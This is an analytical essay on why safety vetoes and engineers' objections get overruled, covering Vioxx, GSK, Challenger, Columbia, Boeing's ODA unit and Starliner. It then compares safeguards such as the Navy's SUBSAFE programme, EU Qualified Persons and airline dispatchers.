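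Merck has always denied wrongdoing. *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), written for the company, called any suggestion that it had acted improperly "simply false". A special committee of Merck's directors hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to investigate, which took 20 months. Merck announced in 2006 that the firm had found that senior managers acted with integrity, though the lawyers did not endorse everything employees had done. A securities lawyer not involved in the litigation told the Los Angeles Times that such a conclusion from Merck's own counsel "cannot possibly be surprising". The withdrawal of Vioxx in 2004 is better evidence of good faith because it was so expensive, but it does not show that Merck responded well to VIGOR four years earlier, when the evidence was easier to explain away.

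### Why advice stopped drugs that a legal veto did not

Outside standing probably helps, though these cases may not show that it matters more than legal authority. GSK could end Eckard's employment, while the most Merck could do to Weinblatt was stop offering him work. Eckard's warnings also went to executives who could ignore them privately, and the FDA heard them only after she had lost her job. A board's recommendation to stop is much harder to hide, because the sponsor has to give the trial's doctors and patients some explanation.

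But Eckard was a manager from headquarters recommending a shutdown, so she was not using the legal veto. Section 211.22 gives that veto to the quality unit and does not cover the shutdown she recommended. At Cidra, the plant's managers chose the head of quality. The case is better evidence that a company can weaken a legal veto from within than that the veto fails when used. The plant did reject many Avandamet batches in late 2002 because some tablets were too strong and others too weak.

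The evidence of harm was also very different. The boards in the torcetrapib and APPROVe trials could count deaths or blood clots in two comparable groups. At Cidra, nobody could point to an injured patient, and a shutdown would have lowered the chance of injuries that might never have happened. Pfizer and Merck might have responded as slowly as GSK to a board that objected to poor record-keeping. In VIGOR, where the evidence was ambiguous, the board did not recommend stopping the trial.

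None of this shows how often quality units or trial boards prevail, because the well-known cases are as unrepresentative as those in the bank inquiries. A factory that destroys a rejected batch has no reason to announce it, and a board that persuades a company to lower a dose will attract little attention.

To estimate fairly how often companies overrule their quality units, researchers would need factories' own records of which batches the unit first rejected and how many of those the company later released without a new test or a documented error. For trial boards, researchers could compare the boards' written recommendations with what the sponsors did next. Even a complete set of recommendations would leave out trials that had no board, such as Merck's Alzheimer's study.

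## Why did engineers' objections fail at NASA and Boeing?

Engineers who objected at NASA and Boeing often had evidence that suggested danger without proving it, as in the VIGOR trial. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching, but their managers reversed the advice after NASA officials criticized the data. In 2003, NASA managers turned down requests for pictures that might have shown the damage to another shuttle, Columbia. At Boeing, some employees who approve aircraft on the regulator's behalf have reported pressure to sign off. In 2024, however, NASA refused to bring two astronauts home in a Boeing capsule when it had another capsule available.

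### The night before Challenger's launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of its two booster rockets had leaked burning gas. Each booster was a stack of segments, and a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

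Thiokol had something close to a veto. Before each flight, every contractor had to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was fit to fly, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Thiokol had signed for the boosters on 9 January. But on the afternoon of 27 January, its engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the site, asked for Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to be involved so that engineers rather than programme managers would make the decision.

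In a first telephone conference at 5.45 p.m., Thiokol's staff suggested waiting to launch until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

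The main conference began at 8.45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented about 14 charts, some handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the gap would be like trying to "shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". The first ring would take longer to seal, and by then the second ring might no longer be able to back it up. His main evidence came from the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the first ring in both boosters and left jet-black grease behind it.

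Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left much more soot, which he had seen when he inspected the parts. When the others asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation, which was not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

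George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the contractor's advice not to launch, but he would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joseph Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster also declined to support a launch, so the veto had worked up to this point.

Mulloy then argued against the recommendation. NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints, and he thought Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

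Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, and they took about thirty. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president there, said they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Each gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. Mason cited tests in which rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed. These were reasonable arguments about erosion, but Boisjoly was mainly worried that a cold ring would seal too late.

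At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida after the call, and they told him it was not his concern. Around midnight they telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument over the seals.

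Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Marshall's managers bypassed the officials in charge of the launch. Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore, all told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy argued that the launch broke no rule and that he and Thiokol had resolved the matter at their own level.

### From proving safety to proving danger

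Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. He said of that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly had the same impression during the call. But Mason said the NASA officials' remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many other flights.

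Whoever has to prove their case will lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the engineers' data are consistent with any risk of disaster between 0.5% and 20%. The engineers then can't show whether the risk is above or below 1%. If NASA requires proof that the risk is below 1% before it launches, the shuttle stays on the ground. If NASA requires proof that the risk is above 1% before it cancels a launch, the shuttle flies.

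Thiokol's engineers faced an even harder test, because Lund thought they had to prove that the motor would not work. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail on launch day. So a proof that all of them would fail in the cold would have been wrong.

Better analysis could have made the engineers' case stronger. In the conference, the argument about temperature centred on two launches, one cold and one warm, that had both leaked gas past a ring. The commission later counted all the earlier flights, including those with no damage. Rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was about 1 in 300. Thiokol and NASA had these figures before the launch, but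 nobody had put them together. Even with this analysis, a manager who wanted proof could have replied that all those shuttles had come back safely.

### Was it pressure or habit?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". McDonald testified to the commission that NASA had told Thiokol to reassess the data because the 53°F limit was not acceptable. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The commission also described broader schedule pressure, as NASA was trying to work up to 24 flights a year.

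According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, some people suspected that the White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address that evening, but nobody ever proved it. Others thought Thiokol's managers were worried about their bid for a new booster contract, which would be ordinary commercial pressure.

The commission also criticised how Marshall had handled earlier warnings. NASA had classified the seals since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a first ring failed to seal, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

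The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with much of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had not knowingly broken rules or gambled with the crew's lives. When engineers first found erosion on the rings, they and their managers studied it, decided the margin was adequate and approved the next flight, which returned safely. When they found more erosion, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts what its original standards did not allow. In her account, waivers were part of official procedure, and nobody used them to hide anything.

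Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Boisjoly said that one of the charts he showed that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly despite the erosion, and that he had been comfortable with those reasons at normal temperatures. Aldrich learned after the accident that Marshall did not class ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody filed the reports that would have brought each case to his office.

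Vaughan and the commission agree that NASA was under pressure to fly often, but disagree about its effect. The commission described managers who pushed a contractor to change its position and kept problems from their superiors. Vaughan thought the pressure worked slowly, by shaping what everyone regarded as an acceptable risk. In her view, Marshall's managers applied their usual demand for hard numbers on the night before the launch, and the engineers had few to support their argument against launching.

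If the commission is right, making sure objections reach the top should help. But senior officials had learned from the same safe flights, so they might have approved the launch too if Vaughan is right. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, but he said this after seven people had died, which may have influenced his answer.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Habit explains why Marshall's managers found the warning implausible, but Thiokol's dependence on NASA as a customer better explains why its managers, who had recommended against launching, changed their minds in half an hour. Lund's statement that the usual burden of proof had switched is also hard to reconcile with the view that everyone followed normal practice.

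### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke through the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. The board put as much weight on NASA's history and culture as on the foam. Vaughan contributed to the report's chapter comparing the accident with Challenger, which it closely resembled. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

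Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after launch, but the film did not show what the foam had done to the wing. The board found that NASA staff made three separate requests for images, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who needed the images, found no one with a formal requirement, and stopped a request that had already reached the Defense Department. The engineers assessing the damage had asked through their own engineering managers instead of the mission's official channel.

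The engineers had to show that the pictures were necessary before they could get them, but they needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was. The board concluded that the engineers, like Thiokol's 17 years earlier, had to prove the shuttle was unsafe. They had staff and time but were starved of information about the wing. Pictures might have made a difference, because the board judged that another shuttle could possibly have rescued the crew if NASA had found the damage early in the flight.

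NASA's safety staff could not force the issue. The board found that they depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, which weakened them as independent advisers. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard reporting systems and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted a separate safety organisation with direct authority over safety staff at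 every level.

Before Challenger, Mulloy could waive a constraint he had imposed himself, and his project could leave erosion out of the anomaly reports. Under the board's proposal, engineers outside the project would have decided both questions. Independence would not fully protect them from the normalisation of deviance, though, because they would see the same run of safe flights as everyone else.

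### Boeing staff who sign for the regulator

In civil aviation, Boeing employees hold some of the powers that the board wanted NASA's engineers to have, but they work for the company whose aircraft they approve. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new design and each aircraft built to it. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself, so US law allows it to delegate some of the work to manufacturers through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

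The FAA decides which approvals to keep and leaves the others to a unit of Boeing employees. For example, an engineer in the unit might examine a test report on a door latch and decide whether the latch meets the regulations. The engineer makes that decision for the FAA, but Boeing pays the engineer's salary. Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the approvals, so they are a form of required assent, much like the quality unit's approval of a drug batch.

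Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. Boeing had evidence of pressure on its ODA unit before the crashes. In a 2016 internal survey, cited in a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, 39% of the ODA staff who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

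The committee also reported that in 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because they were concerned that presenting it as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. The employee's agreement looks more like capture than pressure. Neither finding proves that a more independent unit would have prevented the crashes. The FAA's own staff also approved the aircraft, without fully understanding how powerful MCAS had become.

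Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act bans supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with the unit's members, for example through harassment or threats, and lets the FAA fine offenders. It also protects members' right to talk directly to FAA staff and requires the FAA to approve each person the company appoints to the unit.

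In 2021, after the law passed, an Inspector General still found that Boeing's arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising the unit's management, but that managers could still retaliate against members through their salaries and the rankings used to choose whom to furlough. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

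A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. None of the 177 people on board was seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, as well as ineffective FAA inspections and audits, according to Michigan Public (2025).

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of quality system breaches at Boeing's 737 factory and at a supplier (FAA, 2025). The FAA also found that a member of Boeing's ODA unit had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and that a Boeing employee from outside the unit then pressured the member to sign it off so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This evidence is unusually direct because the regulator identified the refusal,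 the pressure and the commercial reason for it.

It is also evidence that the check partly worked, since the member recognised the problem and the FAA found out about the pressure. But the FAA did not say whether the member signed. The proposed fine for all the violations together was the most the law allowed, but it was well under a tenth of the price of one new 737 MAX, so it would do little to deter a manager with a late delivery from applying similar pressure.

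Boeing told Ars Technica that it regretted the door-plug accident and was continuing to strengthen its safety culture. The company had 30 days to respond to the proposed penalties. Later that month, the FAA again let Boeing's unit issue final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating with FAA inspectors. The FAA had taken that power away after the crashes and later production problems.

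### Starliner came home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on 5 June 2024 with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a test flight planned for one or two weeks. As it approached the International Space Station, five of its thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes how the crew and controllers got four of the thrusters working again and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent much of the summer arguing over whether the astronauts could safely return in the capsule.

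NASA decided in late August to bring Starliner back without its crew. Ken Bowersox, the agency's head of space operations, said "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" before having a problem, according to The Space Review. Lund had given much the same reason in 1986, when he said Thiokol did not know how far below 53°F it could safely go, but this time the uncertainty was enough to keep the crew off the flight.

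NASA's caution was reasonable, even though Starliner landed safely in September. One of the thrusters on its crew module failed on the way down, and investigators later concluded that losing its only backup as well would have killed a crew.

NASA made a good decision about the Starliner capsule but reached it badly, according to the agency's investigation, published in February 2026. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. Some felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing against the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings, and people berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. Staff saw leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew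 programme as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent, according to the investigators' report, quoted in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026).

NASA was Boeing's customer, but its officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing's interpretation of the data because they feared the company might leave the programme, Roulette reported for Reuters. NASA wanted two American companies that could carry astronauts, and the other was SpaceX. At Thiokol, by contrast, the contractor had been afraid of losing NASA as a customer.

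The same wish to keep Boeing affected how NASA classified the flight. NASA did not declare a mishap when the thrusters failed. Declaring one would have given its safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA at first let the commercial crew programme investigate itself. Leaving the flight unclassified was a kind of bypassing and resembles Marshall's failure to class erosion as an anomaly.

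Most of the objections that failed were raised before Starliner's crewed launch. Tests before 2019 had suggested that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits, and thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. Investigators of those flights often stopped before they found the root cause, or accepted the failure as an unexplained anomaly. NASA then agreed to fly astronauts without resolving the problem. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, a launch date was less than six months away, so engineers spent about two thirds of that time preparing for a launch that seemed imminent.

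The interviews are limited evidence because the people quoted are anonymous, and those who felt ignored may have had more to say than those who were satisfied. Isaacman had bought two private flights from SpaceX and had long criticised Boeing. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, so his views are more likely to have affected how he presented the findings than the findings themselves. Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes".

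Refusing was also easier in 2024 than in 1986. The failures had happened publicly, in orbit, and NASA could see them in the flight data. Most importantly, the astronauts could wait at the station and come home in a SpaceX capsule, which they did in March 2025. NASA's policy of having two companies gave its managers this alternative, although it had also made them reluctant to give up on Starliner.

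NASA may lose the option it had in 2024 of bringing Starliner's crew home in SpaceX's capsule, which SpaceX intends to retire within a few years. In September 2026 NASA was planning to fly Starliner with cargo by December and with astronauts no earlier than 2028, after spending another $359 million on upgrades and rocket certification, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). If Starliner then has trouble with a crew on board, refusing to bring them home in it could have far worse consequences for NASA than it did in 2024.

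## What makes a refusal hard to overrule?

Morton Thiokol had to certify its boosters before the space shuttle could fly, and GSK's quality unit had to approve every batch of drugs before sale. Yet Thiokol's managers signed off despite their engineers' objections, and adulterated drugs left GSK's plant. A refusal should be harder to overrule if the rules also keep the activity stopped during a dispute, set in advance what evidence is needed, and make the signer answerable to the law as well as to a manager. The US Navy's rules for certifying submarines do some of this, and European rules for releasing medicines attempt all of it.

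### Approval and silence

If a risk officer only has a right to object, managers can get a deal through by keeping quiet about it until it is too late to object. Requiring the officer's signature blocks this simplest kind of bypassing. It also makes overruling more awkward, because a superior who wants to go ahead has to find someone else entitled to sign. But managers may be able to choose who that is, or avoid needing a signature at all, as the mortgage lender's loan officers did by altering applicants' details.

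Rules also differ on whether a company can go ahead while the veto holder is still deciding. Under a February 2026 draft of the EU's new medicines directive from the Council of the European Union (2026), a company that plans to make or import active ingredients must register at least 60 days before it starts. It may start if the authority has not announced an inspection within 60 days of receiving the form. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, a finished batch of medicine stays in quarantine until a named person certifies it, however long that takes.

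The default for unreviewed work determines who suffers when the checkers are short of staff. Suppose a factory makes ten batches a day and its quality staff can properly review eight. If batches ship unless someone objects, two a day go out unreviewed, and the managers who set the staff budget may never notice. If each batch needs approval before it ships, 40 unsold batches pile up in a month of 20 working days, which gives those managers a strong reason to hire someone. However, they could also clear the pile by pressing the staff to spend less time on each batch.

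Stopping by default suits decisions that are few, large and hard to reverse, but some businesses could not operate that way. TD Bank let transactions through unless its monitoring flagged them, so its flat compliance budget caused no delays that customers would have noticed. If every payment had waited for a compliance officer, the staff shortage would have been obvious within days, but hardly anyone would have wanted an account there.

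### What the inspectors found on Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy thinks one or more pipe joints failed and let the sea into the engine room. In the Navy's account, salt spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

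Thresher had about 3,000 of these joints. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

If the Navy had already required the yard to test every joint when more than 2% of a sample failed, the limit for the 145 joints sampled would have been two failures. About 20 failed, so the yard would have had to test the other 2,855 or ask someone for an exemption. An inspector would not have needed to persuade anyone that Thresher was likely to sink.

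The main advantage of fixing the evidence standard in advance is that it leaves less room to argue over the standard, or to switch the burden of proof, when a decision is due. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA had no rule about the temperature of the joints, so Thiokol's engineers had to argue for a new one while everyone waited for an answer. A standard written months earlier is set before anyone knows which launch it will delay. But managers can still change the standard or the way they measure against it, as JPMorgan's did with its risk model. How hard a refusal is to overrule also depends on who can grant exceptions.

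### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, less than two months after Thresher sank. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and help a submarine recover from flooding, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan, then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, said the Navy certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing of these parts.

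Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", the records workers make as they do the job, such as weld forms and pressure test results. Each worker signs to confirm that the work met the requirements. If these records are missing, the Navy will not certify the part, even if a skilled worker did the job perfectly. A reviewer who wants to refuse therefore only has to point to the missing record, whereas Roger Boisjoly had to quantify the danger of a cold O-ring and could not.

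The Navy also divides authority over each submarine among three parties:

- The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and for complying with the safety rules.
- The technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides whether to allow exceptions to them.
- The safety office runs the programme and audits the shipyards and other organisations that do the work.

When a new submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official. The technical authority and the safety office must agree, and their representatives must be present. Any of the three can stop the process until an issue is "satisfactorily resolved", and the official must check that everyone agrees and deal with any dissent. The submarine then goes on sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before allowing unrestricted operations.

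These rules would have blocked two of the moves that preceded Challenger's loss. Lawrence Mulloy waived a constraint alone, whereas a submarine's programme manager has to ask the technical authority. Marshall's managers kept objections from the person deciding, which would be difficult if the objectors were sitting in the same room.

The veto can still be lost in other ways. The official who certifies new submarines is the executive in charge of submarine programmes, who presumably wants them delivered, so the veto's strength depends a lot on what this person accepts as a resolution. The Navy has also redrawn the boundary of what SUBSAFE covers, for example as submarines became better at recovering from flooding. That may be sensible, but a part moved outside the boundary no longer needs anyone's approval. The group that approves changes to SUBSAFE's policy includes programme managers as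 well as senior technical and safety staff.

The rules also do not guarantee enough staff. From 1998 the Navy's engineering command hired more than 1,000 engineers, but departures reduced the net gain to only 300. Sullivan told Congress he was still worried about whether the command could properly support and check submarine work in the near future. His job gave him reason to praise SUBSAFE, so this admission is more credible than his praise.

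The programme also came close to the normalisation of deviance. In the mid-1980s audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed or caused incidents. A senior review group concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy responded with stricter compliance and more independent checks. It also requires staff to attend annual training, where they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. After a run of safe dives, people come to see the rules as excessive, and the recording is meant to counter that belief.

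### How good is SUBSAFE's record?

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls SUBSAFE "wildly successful", and the figures seem to support this. According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and the evidence suggests that the programme would not have prevented its loss. As of October 2003, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

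At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, but that rate includes primitive early boats and accidents during two world wars. In the seventeen and a half years between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only two submarines, Cochino in 1949 after battery explosions and Stickleback in 1958 after a collision. At that rate it would have lost four or five in the next 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 6%.

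This calculation leaves out Thresher because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to its loss. A count that starts just after a disaster will tend to show an improvement whatever anyone does. The submarines also changed, as nuclear boats replaced diesel ones. SUBSAFE probably made submarines safer, since it dealt directly with faults that investigators had found on Thresher, but the loss record is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

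The record is even less useful for showing which rule mattered. The safety office became an independent organisation only in 1985, and the Navy had lost no certified submarine in the programme's 22 years before that. Separating the three authorities may still have been wise, given how standards had slipped by then, but the case for it rests on what the reviews of the 1980s found, and the number of submarines lost can't confirm it.

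### A duty that belongs to one person

SUBSAFE relies on officials and offices, while European medicines law adds a duty on a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), who must certify every batch before a company can sell it. The role dates from 1975 and exists in the EU and the UK. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001) makes the QP responsible for ensuring that each batch complies with the law and the product's licence "without prejudice to his relationship" with the manufacturer. The QP still has an employer, but the employer's orders do not remove this duty.

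The penalties for the QP are personal too. The European Parliament and Council's directive requires member states to enforce the duty through administrative measures or a professional code, and allows them to suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin. In the UK, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025) treats certifying a batch without the necessary checks as professional misconduct, even if unintentional. A professional body can strike the QP off its register, and the regulator can remove the QP's name from a manufacturer's licence. The code advises QPs to have indemnity insurance.

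Personal liability makes a QP more expensive to capture. Suppose a QP expects to earn £1.5 million in the rest of their career and sees a 2% chance that a wrongful certification will be discovered and end it. The expected cost of giving in is £30,000, so a QP who cared only about money would refuse a £10,000 bonus but accept a promotion worth £50,000. If inspectors were twice as likely to catch the QP, the expected cost would rise to £60,000 and the QP would refuse the promotion too. The deterrent effect of personal liability therefore depends heavily on how often regulators inspect.

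Limits on the QP's discretion also make a refusal harder to overrule. Annex 16 lets a QP certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process, but only if the ingredients, packaging and product meet their registered specifications. Someone must also have investigated the departure thoroughly, and its effect must be negligible. A manager can press a QP to call the effect of a small departure negligible, but the QP has no power to certify a product that fails its specification.

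The QP still depends on other people's information. Annex 16 requires the QP to ensure personally only that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into the register. The QP can delegate 21 other matters, including supplier audits and test results, but remains responsible for them. Invented results like Ranbaxy's could deceive a conscientious QP, at least until an audit exposed them.

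A company can also replace a QP who refuses, or take the batch to another one. The UK code expects QPs at the same site to know about each other's activities, discuss significant differences over decisions, and refer any they can't settle to senior managers. A QP who is still concerned may go to the regulator. This makes it harder for a company to find another QP who will sign, but the senior managers may be the people who want the batch sold. Smaller companies often hire QPs on contract, and could remove a difficult one by letting the contract end.

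Under the code, QPs can get confidential advice about "undue pressures" from their professional body, preferably after informing their employer. Each body can put them in touch with an experienced QP. The professional bodies evidently expect QPs to come under pressure, but the code has no figures on how often this happens or how many have lost their jobs after refusing a batch. Without such figures, it is hard to know whether the duty protects QPs from their managers or mainly gives regulators someone to punish.

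In France, the provisions reproduced by French Business Law require a drug company's "responsible pharmacist" to tell the head of the national medicines agency about any disagreement with management over rules that protect public health. The pharmacist must also take part in board discussions that affect these duties, according to the Ordre national des pharmaciens, the profession's governing body. Managers can still disagree with the pharmacist, but unlike the GSK executives whom Cheryl Eckard warned, they can't count on keeping the disagreement inside the company.

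The EU's new directive would address one way that companies underfund their checkers. It allows a central factory to oversee smaller manufacturing sites elsewhere, and one QP may be responsible for them all. The Council of the European Union's draft requires the QP's resources to match the number of these sites and how much work they do, and the company must prove this when it registers each new site. A company could not keep its checking budget flat for nine years while production grew, as TD Bank did while its transactions grew. The European Parliament approved the new rules on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028.

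### Two signatures for every flight

US airlines apply a joint veto to thousands of flights a day. A dispatcher on the ground plans the route and fuel and follows the weather. Under federal rules for scheduled airlines, the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight, and they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If either later thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or replan it. Both hold federal certificates, which they can lose.

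Under this arrangement, an aircraft stays at the gate unless the captain and the dispatcher both agree to release it. The two have different information and incentives. The captain will be on board, and so has a stronger reason to be cautious than a bonus could provide, while the dispatcher may know more about a storm 800 miles away.

A second signature improves safety most if the two people make different mistakes. If each catches 90% of unsafe flights and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 99%. If they rely on the same faulty forecast, the second signature adds almost nothing. A second signature also increases unnecessary refusals. If each person wrongly refuses 2% of safe flights, almost 4% of safe flights will be delayed. An airline can tolerate these delays more easily than a company with a single product to launch, and managers probably accept the rule partly because each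 refusal does the airline little harm.

The rules for charter flights do not require a dispatcher. The captain instead shares responsibility with the airline's director of operations, a senior manager with more reason to worry about revenue. But charter airlines also fly to different places on less regular schedules, so comparing their accident rates with those of airlines that must use dispatchers would not show what the dispatcher contributes.

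### Would these rules survive competition?

The Navy has no commercial rival, so it doesn't lose a customer to a competitor when a submarine leaves the yard three months late. SUBSAFE faces pressure over cost and schedule, which are part of the programme manager's job, but it has never been exposed to the kind of race between rivals that Bouvard and Lee describe.

QPs and dispatchers work for competing firms, yet their vetoes have lasted for decades. The most likely explanation is that the law imposes the same check on every competitor, so no airline can gain an advantage by releasing flights without a dispatcher's signature. This fits Bouvard and Lee's case for mandatory standards. It also means that the vetoes' survival is not good evidence that one firm could voluntarily adopt a similar rule and keep it while its rivals moved faster.

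Relying on SUBSAFE also introduces selection bias. People study it because it seems to have worked, and a similar programme that declined would have attracted less attention. The failures at Thiokol, GSK and Boeing help to correct for this, since all three companies also required assent. But Thiokol's managers held the signing authority themselves, GSK could choose its plant's head of quality, and Boeing's managers could affect the signers' pay. These cases show that required assent is not enough, though stricter rules might not have preserved the veto in every case, because managers under the same pressure might have found another way around it.

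A strict veto causes delays, which can harm the people it is supposed to protect. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* asked QPs what they would do if inspectors had declared that a factory in a medicine's supply chain did not comply with good manufacturing practice. Of the 413 respondents, 44% would be prepared to certify a batch anyway to avoid a shortage, and 60% would if the medicine was critical, meaning patients could die or suffer severe harm without it and had no good alternative. More than 90% thought they would need to contact the authorities first.

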